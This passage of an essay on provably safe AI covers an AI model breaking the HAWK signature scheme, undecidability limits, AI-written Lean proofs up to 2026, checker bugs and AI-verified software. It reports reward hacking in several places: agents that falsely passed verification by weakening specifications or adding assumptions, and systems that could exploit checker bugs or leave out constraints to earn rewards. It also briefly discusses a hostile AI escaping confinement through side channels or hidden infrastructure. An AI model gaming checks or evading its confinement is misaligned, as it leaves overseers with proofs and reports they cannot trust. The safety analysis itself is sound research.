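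The negotiations also revealed a problem with the specification. The participants had to ask what counts as picking a lock, for instance whether a robot arm may take the master key from somebody's pocket.

### HAWK and an assumption about mathematics

Assumptions can also fail without any physical attack. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), researchers at the university and at the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica helped design it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency.

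HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, an attacker has to work out how two descriptions of the same lattice correspond. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack easier, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found such a symmetry. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The researcher who guided the model did not specialize in lattices.

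The symmetry effectively halves the length of the key. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the estimated number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, a day after Anthropic published it.

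Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the selection process exists to find such flaws. But a proof that a program implements HAWK correctly would not have helped, because the weakness was in the underlying mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts also rely on cryptographic keys, so they need similar assumptions. The HAWK case shows how a capable AI system can defeat a security claim by finding a weakness in its assumptions, without disproving a theorem.

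A separate problem in HAWK came from an assumption about how people would use it. Its specification claimed several extra security properties, some of which must hold even if an attacker chooses their own public key. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted the claim for HAWK as specified. The signature verifier hardly checks whether a public key is valid, so an attacker can register a specially made one. This kind of error is easier to fix than a false belief about lattices, since a program can check keys before it accepts them.

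### What undecidability rules out

Some critics go further and argue that computer science makes provable safety impossible. The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* by Alfonseca and colleagues. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the paper's core argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Turing had shown that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program ever does something unsafe. For any program $P$, one could write a new program that runs $P$ and then does the unsafe thing. The new program is unsafe exactly if $P$ stops, so the safety procedure would also solve Turing's problem and therefore cannot exist.

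The Cambridge researchers reply that engineers only need to know about the program they are going to run, which they can write so that it is easy to analyse. They don't need a procedure that works for all programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has many proofs, even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligent system could run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answers that developers could design a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That answer is harder to accept now than it was in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run their own code, as the agents that attacked HAWK did. But a gatekeeper could still refuse to run any program that arrives without a proof of safety, and checking a finished proof always takes a finite number of steps. Rice's theorem then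 implies only that the gatekeeper will reject some safe programs because they have no safety proof in the gatekeeper's proof system.

A newer result concerns AI systems that judge programs. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". They call it trusted if people assume that it is safe. It counts as AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, where the system $A$ always gives an answer in the end, the argument goes as follows:

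1. Write a program $G$ that asks $A$ whether $G$ always stops. If $A$ answers yes, $G$ runs forever. Otherwise, $G$ stops immediately.
2. If $A$ answered yes, its answer would be false. A safe system makes no false claims, so $A$ does not answer yes.
3. $G$ therefore stops.
4. Anyone who trusts $A$ can follow these steps and prove that $G$ stops, although $A$ itself can never say so.

Adding this one answer to $A$ does not help, because someone can write a new $G$ for the resulting system. Time limits don't avoid the problem completely either. For any limit $T$, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a question about what a program does within $T$ steps. People can settle it with a short proof, but the system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost $T$ steps. They prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities. If these must be within 0.25 of the truth, the system always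 abstains on some program that stops with probability at least 0.99.

A gatekeeper can acceptably answer "don't know" and block $G$. Users then lose a program that was written only to contradict the gatekeeper. The theorem rules out AGI in this sense because the definition allows no exceptions, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that the result concerns the worst case and that looser definitions may be good enough in practice. They also define safety differently from the 2024 framework, as never making a false claim. A system that meets this definition could still do enormous damage, for instance by giving accurate instructions to a criminal.

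The undecidability results rule out a verifier that approves every safe program and rejects every unsafe one, but they allow a cautious verifier that never approves an unsafe program but may reject some safe ones. They also have little to do with the difficulties of brakes, cells and memory chips, which would remain even if a computer could decide every mathematical question.

### Better AI and the competition from general systems

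Dickson expected AI to become good at proving theorems, and by 2026 it had. He doubted that it would help enough with the earlier steps, modelling the world and writing the specification. He argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on physics and biology, so even adding many AI experts might not make a decisive difference. He thought only superintelligence might, and that by the time it existed it would be too late.

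Ammann expects AI to help much sooner. She compares AI modelling assistants to the coding assistants programmers already use. They could draft parts of a model, suggest corrections and look for surprising consequences, while people check the result. The HAWK case supports her view to some extent, because an AI system found a weak assumption that human reviewers had missed. But that assumption was mathematical, and the system could test its ideas on a computer. Somebody has to test a new tyre on ice to find out how it grips, and even many fast AI researchers would have to wait for that experiment. AI is therefore likely to help most with the parts of a world model for which good data already exist.

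Hatfield-Dodds has a different worry, that verified systems would be too weak to replace general AI. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, learned systems will still do some tasks, and the risks of those systems will remain. One commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects thought that requiring proven programs in all dangerous applications would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification.

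This is a strong objection to replacing neural networks altogether. Nobody has written an explicit program that can hold a conversation as well as a large language model, and the programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted from networks did very simple tasks. The objection is weaker against a design in which a neural network makes proposals and a verifier checks them, since the network keeps its abilities. The loss then depends on how many good proposals the verifier rejects. For a power grid, where engineers have good models, this loss may be acceptable. Ammann herself excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do.

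Hatfield-Dodds also argues that AI cannot be kept as a mere tool, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out. This is a good argument against relying on tools to stay tools. But if a gatekeeper checks every action before it takes effect, it checks these actions too. The danger remains wherever people run the system without a gatekeeper.

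### Narrower aims

When questioned about Dickson's essay, Omohundro said he wants to protect infrastructure so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot, for example, extract cryptographic keys. This is a more limited aim than proving that an AGI behaves well. When a commenter pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, he agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. Ammann also limits her version of guaranteed safe AI to systems that are too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

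In October 2025, Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the subject, went further in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. Like Russell and colleagues, he thinks that proofs cannot show that a specification is the right one. He also thinks directly verifying large neural networks is hopeless, and regards Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs as roughly a negative result, because the method would take too much computation for real models. He calls formal verification one of several layers of defence, all imperfect, and blames earlier position papers for suggesting otherwise.

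Dougherty would use proofs to strengthen software that many other defences depend on, such as SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. He also wants to confine AI systems so that they can affect the world only through code that they have proved correct. He admits that a superintelligent system could probably still escape through a physical side channel. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay from Stanford, proposes a similar division of work, in which a formal system checks the long mechanical part of an argument and a person decides whether the argument answers the right question. This plan relies on AI being able to produce the mechanical part.

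## AI-written proofs in mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Supporters of provably safe AI answer many objections by arguing that AI should make proofs of safety practical. People have proved few large systems correct because the proofs took so much skilled labour. AI can now do that labour, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small proof checker confirms each step. Omohundro made this argument against Dickson, and the 2023 plan he wrote with Tegmark depends on it.

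Mathematics is a good place to test the claim about labour, because people know how much work formal proofs used to take. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that its formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The developers of seL4 needed about as much labour for their kernel.

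### Training a translator and a prover together

AI systems used to have few formal proofs to learn from, although there is plenty of mathematics written in ordinary language. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, could remove this shortage. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* splits the problem into translating statements and translating proofs. A proof checker cannot confirm that a translated statement means what the mathematician intended.

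In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google and later a co-author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, proposed training translation and proof search together. In outline, the system repeats four steps:

1. A translator reads an informal statement and proposes several formal versions.
2. A prover searches for a proof of each version, and the proof checker confirms any proof it finds.
3. The translator trains on the versions that the prover managed to prove, and the prover trains on the new proofs.
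4. Both move on to harder texts.

Suppose the text states that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the translator proposes three versions. The first is correct. The second states that the sum is odd, so the prover will never prove it and the translator learns to avoid it. The third states that the sum is even if one of the numbers is both odd and even. The prover can easily prove this because no such number exists, so the system may learn from a worthless translation. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require a translation to help prove other statements, as the original did, a test the third version would fail.

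A proof checker gives the prover a much better training signal than a human rater does. A tired rater may give a high score to a persuasive but wrong answer, whereas Lean rejects a proof with even one bad step. The prover can still cheat by exploiting a bug in the checker, and the translator can cheat more easily by proposing statements that are simple to prove.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early landmark for this kind of training. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, much longer than the contestants had. DeepMind's paper on the result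 appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

AI translated the training problems into Lean, but people translated the olympiad problems by hand. This was sensible because a prover can still practice on a mistranslated training problem, whereas proving a mistranslated olympiad problem doesn't solve the original. Similarly, proving that a system meets an incorrect safety specification doesn't show that the system is safe.

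### From textbooks to the Riemann hypothesis

Within about a year, AI went from needing help with a classic theorem to writing the largest formal proofs in existence. The first four rows of the table come from Hales.

| Date | Result | What AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem | A proof for which people had to step in when the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
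| March 2026 | Best packing of spheres in 24 dimensions | 500,000 lines, later cut to about 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| October 2026 | Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million lines |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has funding until 2029 for a project to formalize a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how dozens of copies of its model Claude completed a formalization before that project did. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. The copies of Claude wrote everything else, apart from some files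 that they adapted from existing projects.

At first the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The attempt succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group. The platform maps which theorems depend on which. An agent picks one statement and proves it assuming the statements it depends on are true, while other agents work on those. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems.

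Before starting on a statement, agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last evening, one agent found that it had approved a false lemma because it had cancelled a multiplication where cancelling is not allowed. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so cancelling the doubling would wrongly imply that 1 equals 7. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so the mistake could have wasted the agents' time but not corrupted the final theorem.

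Fermat's Last Theorem was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize, according to Xena. The mathematics was already known. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that the result shows a great deal about what formalization can now do but nothing about mathematics.

The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a much longer proof. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original over several decades. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a complete formal version from the company Axiom Math. They found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps and had to use a different argument. Formalization can therefore find mistakes that experts have missed, as well as confirm what they already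 believed.

The Riemann hypothesis was an open problem about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published only Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. People now know that the hypothesis is true, although nobody can yet explain the whole proof.

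Smaller projects no longer need a large company. Anthropic reports that agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize a theorem on writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. Taylor has published instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model verify their own papers. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives about $2,000 as the stated computing cost of ten new results from OpenAI, each with a formal proof.

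### How far to trust the checker

Longer proofs also make a faulty checker more worrying, since nobody will notice one bad step among 17 million lines. With the help of AI, Ramana Kumar produced a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that revealed the kernel bug Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the invalid disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof depended on a different bug in each program.

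This attack, which required two bugs at once, is the kind that supporters of provable safety need to worry about. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. A more capable agent might behave differently, especially if its training rewarded it for every accepted proof.

Breitner's response was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), also by de Moura, describes how the proof excludes programming mistakes in the checker. Con-leche is still fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language to guard against faults in the software that runs the first. Volunteers ran con-leche on the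 Riemann proof within days of its completion.

The consistency proof still relies on Lean's official kernel to check it and on the assumption that a form of set theory is consistent. Gödel's theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. AI can therefore help build a more reliable checker, but it cannot remove the obstacle that the 2015 agenda described for agents that must trust their own proof system. For practical purposes, several independent checkers are probably enough, and a wrong statement is now much more likely to cause trouble than a wrong proof.

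### What people still have to read

On Xena, Buzzard's first question about any AI-written proof is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. An AI system that tried to prove it would fail, and somebody would probably look into why.

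Other mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated it. The misstated version requires, in effect, primes $p$ and $q$ with $p + q - n = 0$, which looks equivalent to $p + q = n$. But Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean replaces any result below zero with 0. For $n = 20$, the primes 3 and 3 give 6 − 20, which Lean evaluates to 0. The same pair therefore satisfies the misstated version for every even number from 6 upwards.

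All six kernels correctly accepted the proof. The statement it proves is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis checked, 3 + 3 gives the correct sum only for 6. Anyone who looked at the example of 20 would see the mistake, but might not think to look if the statement were part of a large project.

The amount of reading depends on how many of the necessary definitions people have already checked. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader needs to read only one line, because Mathlib already contains everything it mentions. Anthropic used a tool called comparator to confirm that its agents had proved exactly this statement. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, the tool also confirms that a proof uses only the permitted axioms. The millions of lines of the proof may contain odd definitions or useless lemmas, but these cannot weaken the result.

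The essential definitions for the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that leaves out one of the groups, because the list would then be incomplete and the theorem false. But a definition that lets in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove. Just stating the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

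Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three did. Formal proofs might have prevented the error, but the withdrawals alone are weak evidence of that, because three manuscripts picked at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time.

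The code also covers less than many readers would assume. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from that paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more.

Even when a formal theorem matches the written one, their proofs may differ. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked an OpenAI model to translate into Lean a wrong proof about the polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$. The proof factorises it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial equals 1. The model silently corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down. In one, the written estimate uses four additional derivatives and the formal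 one uses five.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean confirms the theorem and object only to treating the code as a check on the written argument. For safety, a mismatch between the code and the written argument matters less than a mismatch in the theorem, because a car with a correct formal proof does not become dangerous if the explanation is wrong. But engineers could make a serious mistake if they rely on a wrong explanation to decide what they may change. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Like the undecidability results on AI safety, this rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't prevent a careful reader from checking a particular statement.

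Some mathematicians also worry about the definitions that later work will build on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large coordinated effort but think a hasty one would be more likely to do lasting damage than good.

### From mathematics to safety

AI has greatly reduced the labor needed to write formal proofs. At the rate of the Kepler project, people would have needed about 520 work-years to write the 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. The line count overstates the achievement, since about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of others, and the proof is badly written by human standards. But even if only a tenth of the lines were necessary, people would have needed about 52 work-years. The 2015 survey raised the concern that formal verification would stay too expensive for a team in a race to build superintelligence.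 That concern is now much weaker for statements that people can write down exactly.

Proofs still require computing time and maintenance after an AI has found them. A full check of the Fermat code takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 cores. That is acceptable for a theorem but far too slow for a gatekeeper that must approve each action of a moving car. When the agents updated the code to a newer version of Lean, about 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. A company that updates its AI system every week would face such repairs constantly. AI can also make these repairs, provided the statement to be proved stays the same.

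Better search also cannot find a short proof if none exists. Gross and colleagues suspected that errors in neural networks often cancel for no simple reason. An AI mathematician might find a reason they missed. If there is none, proofs about large networks will still need too much computation, as they did in 2024, however easy it becomes to prove theorems in mathematics.

The assumptions are even harder to get from mathematics. The Fermat proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms, which no physical measurement could refute, but a theorem about a car depends on measured facts, such as how hard it can brake on a wet road. An AI system could immediately prove that a car with a half-second delay and brakes that deliver 50 m/s² stops from 10 m/s within 6 m. The theorem is true, but no ordinary car can brake that hard. Lean would just as readily accept a proof that a car with the same delay and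 starting speed, braking at 5 m/s², stops within 15 m. The proofs of 2026 don't help to choose between these braking figures, so the 2024 framework still needs a world model from somewhere else, and the agenda's assumption φ can still be false.

People must also still check the specification, which is easier for mathematicians than for safety engineers. People had agreed for more than 350 years on what Fermat's Last Theorem states, so Buzzard could spot the mistake about 0 immediately. Mathematicians can also test a definition by using it to prove facts they already know. A specification for a new AI system has no such history. The most dangerous mistakes in it are omissions, because they make the specification easier to prove, as in the false Goldbach conjecture and the specification for the braking car, which ignored the lorry behind.

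This is dangerous when the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. If developers reward it for accepted proofs, it can earn the reward by assuming stronger brakes or leaving out the lorry, even if the checker has no bugs. One commenter in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an online discussion, writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. Anthropic's team did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem, where the statement took one line. A safety specification could run to thousands of lines, and people would then need AI help to write and review it.

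The strength of the supporters' argument therefore depends on how exactly mathematics can describe the system. A program's code is already a formal text, so proofs that are easy to produce remove much of the work of verifying software and leave people mainly with the specification and the assumptions about the machine that runs it. For a drone in gusty wind or a virus in a human body, describing the system accurately is harder than writing the proof.

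## AI-written verified software in 2025 and 2026

Software falls between mathematics and the physical world. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does to every bit, so a model of the machine can be nearly exact. Suppose a program finds the midpoint of two numbers by adding them and halving the sum. If both numbers are 2 billion, ordinary arithmetic gives 2 billion, but in the signed 32-bit numbers that many programs use, the sum wraps around to −294,967,296 and the program returns −147,483,648. Engineers can work this out from the machine's definition without measuring it, and a proof based on that definition must account for it.

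The definition leaves out some physical effects, such as the electrical disturbances behind Rowhammer. It also omits the program's users and what they want from it. Engineers could prove that a file manager deletes exactly the files a user selected, but not that the user selected the right ones.

### Programs that come with a proof

In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification, and a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a description in ordinary language, without a proof. Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, proposed vericoding's division of labour with Omohundro in 2023.

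One of the benchmark's tasks is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, and its value is the first digit plus twice the value of the rest. The program must return a list in the same form whose value is the sum. Given 11 (3) and 1 (1), it can return 001 (4). The specification doesn't include a method such as carrying, so the model has to find one and prove that it works for lists of any length.

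Models had five attempts on most tasks. After each attempt, a script searched for known ways of cheating, such as a line that makes the verifier assume a contradiction. The verifier then checked the program and the proof, and the model received any error messages before trying again.

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Bursuc and colleagues removed the faulty ones and tested nine models on the rest.

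| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The often-quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so no single model achieved them. The Lean row leaves out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. Dafny is easier partly because an automatic solver fills in many proof steps and because Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit. Verus also uses a solver, but a proof about Rust code must account for overflow, as in the midpoint example. On tasks about very large whole numbers, at least one model succeeded in 48% of cases in Dafny but only 5% in Verus.

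Bursuc and colleagues also repeated an older test, DafnyBench, in which the program already exists and the model only has to complete the proof. The best model of June 2024 had solved 68% of its 782 tasks. About a year later, the best single model solved 89%, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. The 89% is the fairer figure to compare with the 68%, because both are for a single model.

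Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code. VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark in Rust, is harder because the model must also write the specification. On 687 of its problems, the best published score was 5.5%, by GPT-5.5. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.8% for a team of seven agents based on Claude Opus 4.7, though they had more chances to repair mistakes than GPT-5.5 did.

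### Larger programs

AI agents do much better when they can work on one program for weeks. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs for 22 functions of a widely used compression library. The agents needed 1,595 sessions over 70 days. People controlled what each function may assume and must guarantee. The verification tool could not handle the unusual structure of one function, so its proof covers a rewritten version.

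Slides by Lean FRO (2026) describe a smaller project, on a component that checks programs in the language Move. It took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, the work went roughly four times as fast with AI.

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, a paper from August 2026, AI agents wrote proofs for two libraries without changing any code that runs. Some of their apparent successes were false. The researchers concluded that rules for agents work only if a program enforces them. They added automatic checks that reject a proof if the agent has weakened the specification or introduced new assumptions. They acknowledge that these checks stop only the tricks somebody has thought of.

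### The plan to verify Signal

Signal is a messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp also uses. In October 2025 the verification company Cryspen had proofs for only the core of some new Signal code, and its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described verifying all of Signal's code as "still some distance away". In April 2026, Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a public effort to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation. According to Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), the effort also covers the app itself.

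On 10 November, Google DeepMind published proofs for a central part of this code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. One of the guarantees is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after such a theft, once the two devices have exchanged fresh keys.

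The proofs cover the machine code that an ARM processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the same reason for working on x86 machine code, whose instructions are harder to model than ARM's.

DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and the model of the processor. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but three times the length of the seL4 kernel's code.

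The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messages. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, they leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing. If a faulty generator produced only 1,000 different keys, for example, an attacker could try them all, even though every theorem would still be true. The work found no new flaws in the code it covered. Signal Shot's aim is partly met, but the app on a user's phone remains unverified.

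### Proofs for 123 libraries

The broadest project so far is by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Its authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier proved bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers.

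Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from existing fuzz tests. In a fuzz test, a computer feeds a program enormous numbers of varied inputs and waits for it to crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. Each test has a small entry point that passes the input to a library. The researchers turned these tests into theorems as follows:

1. They compiled the test and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple set of instructions.
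2. They stated that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer put in the code).
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. If a bug made the theorem false, Claude could patch the library and prove the theorem for the patched version.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of programs that Claude could not verify.

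The proofs from Anthropic's work on formally verifying existing software with AI run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

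People spent years verifying the much smaller seL4, but they proved that it does what its specification describes. Most of the new theorems establish only that a program does not fail in certain ways, so comparing them with the seL4 proof overstates the progress. Still, people could not have written proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks.

### What one theorem leaves out

Suppose an XML reader copies the name of each tag into a block of 1,024 bytes. Before copying each byte, the reader checks that it has copied fewer than 1,024 bytes of the name, and otherwise rejects the file. The invariant is that the number of copied bytes never exceeds 1,024. It holds at the start, when no bytes have been copied, and the check preserves it at every step. The reader therefore never writes past the end of the block.

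If the programmer had written "at most 1,024" in the check instead of "fewer than 1,024", a name of length 1,024 would overwrite one byte beyond the block. A fuzz test might never try a name of that length, but a proof would fail at this step and reveal the mistake.

The table gives examples of bugs that could remain in the XML reader after a successful proof.

| Limit of the theorem | A bug that could remain |
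|---|---|
| It excludes only crashes and similar failures | The reader turns a price of 100 into 10 |
| It covers inputs under 64 MB | A 32-bit counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion bytes |
| It assumes a single thread | Another part of the program changes the text while the reader is using it |
| It covers one entry point | A function that the test never calls writes past the end of its memory |
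| It covers RISC-V code and a model of Linux | The compiler makes a mistake only in the version for Intel processors |

The first limit is the most important. A program that ignored its input and exited immediately would also satisfy the theorem. Logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, seldom cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that automated tools therefore rarely detect them. To rule out such bugs with a proof, someone must first write down the rules.

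Sometimes a public standard already specifies what a program should do. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines its data format. This establishes much more about the software's behavior than a proof that it doesn't crash, but few programs have such a precise and widely accepted specification.

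### Wrong and empty specifications

Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the difference between what a user wants and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that closing it will decide whether AI makes software more reliable "or merely more abundant". In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus likewise conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but studies of AI-written code support it.

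Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions from their benchmark. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language. In these cases, the models had correctly solved a different task from the one the researchers had intended to set.

A specification can also be too narrow. *VERINA* (2025), another benchmark, includes a case in which a program receives a list and a number $k$. A model wrote a specification that assumes $k$ is smaller than the number of different values in the list, although the two may be equal. If the list is 4, 7, 9 and $k$ is 3, the input is valid, but the proof guarantees nothing about the result.

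Vempaty and colleagues found an extreme example of programs passing verification with little proved about them. They reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on one set of simple tasks. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any formal requirement on their result, and only 1.9% contained one that referred to a separately written specification. For the rest, Dafny had mainly confirmed that the program was well formed and would finish. The original system was not designed to prove more than this, and 99.1% is not the share of programs proved correct.

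Requiring a link to a specification does not ensure that a program is correct either, because the specification may be too weak. For example, a specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list might require only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 would meet it, although the right answer for 5, 3, 7 is 7. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified program had to refer to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of them failed hidden tests. Some failures may have had other causes, but proving that the programs did what was intended should have prevented most of them.

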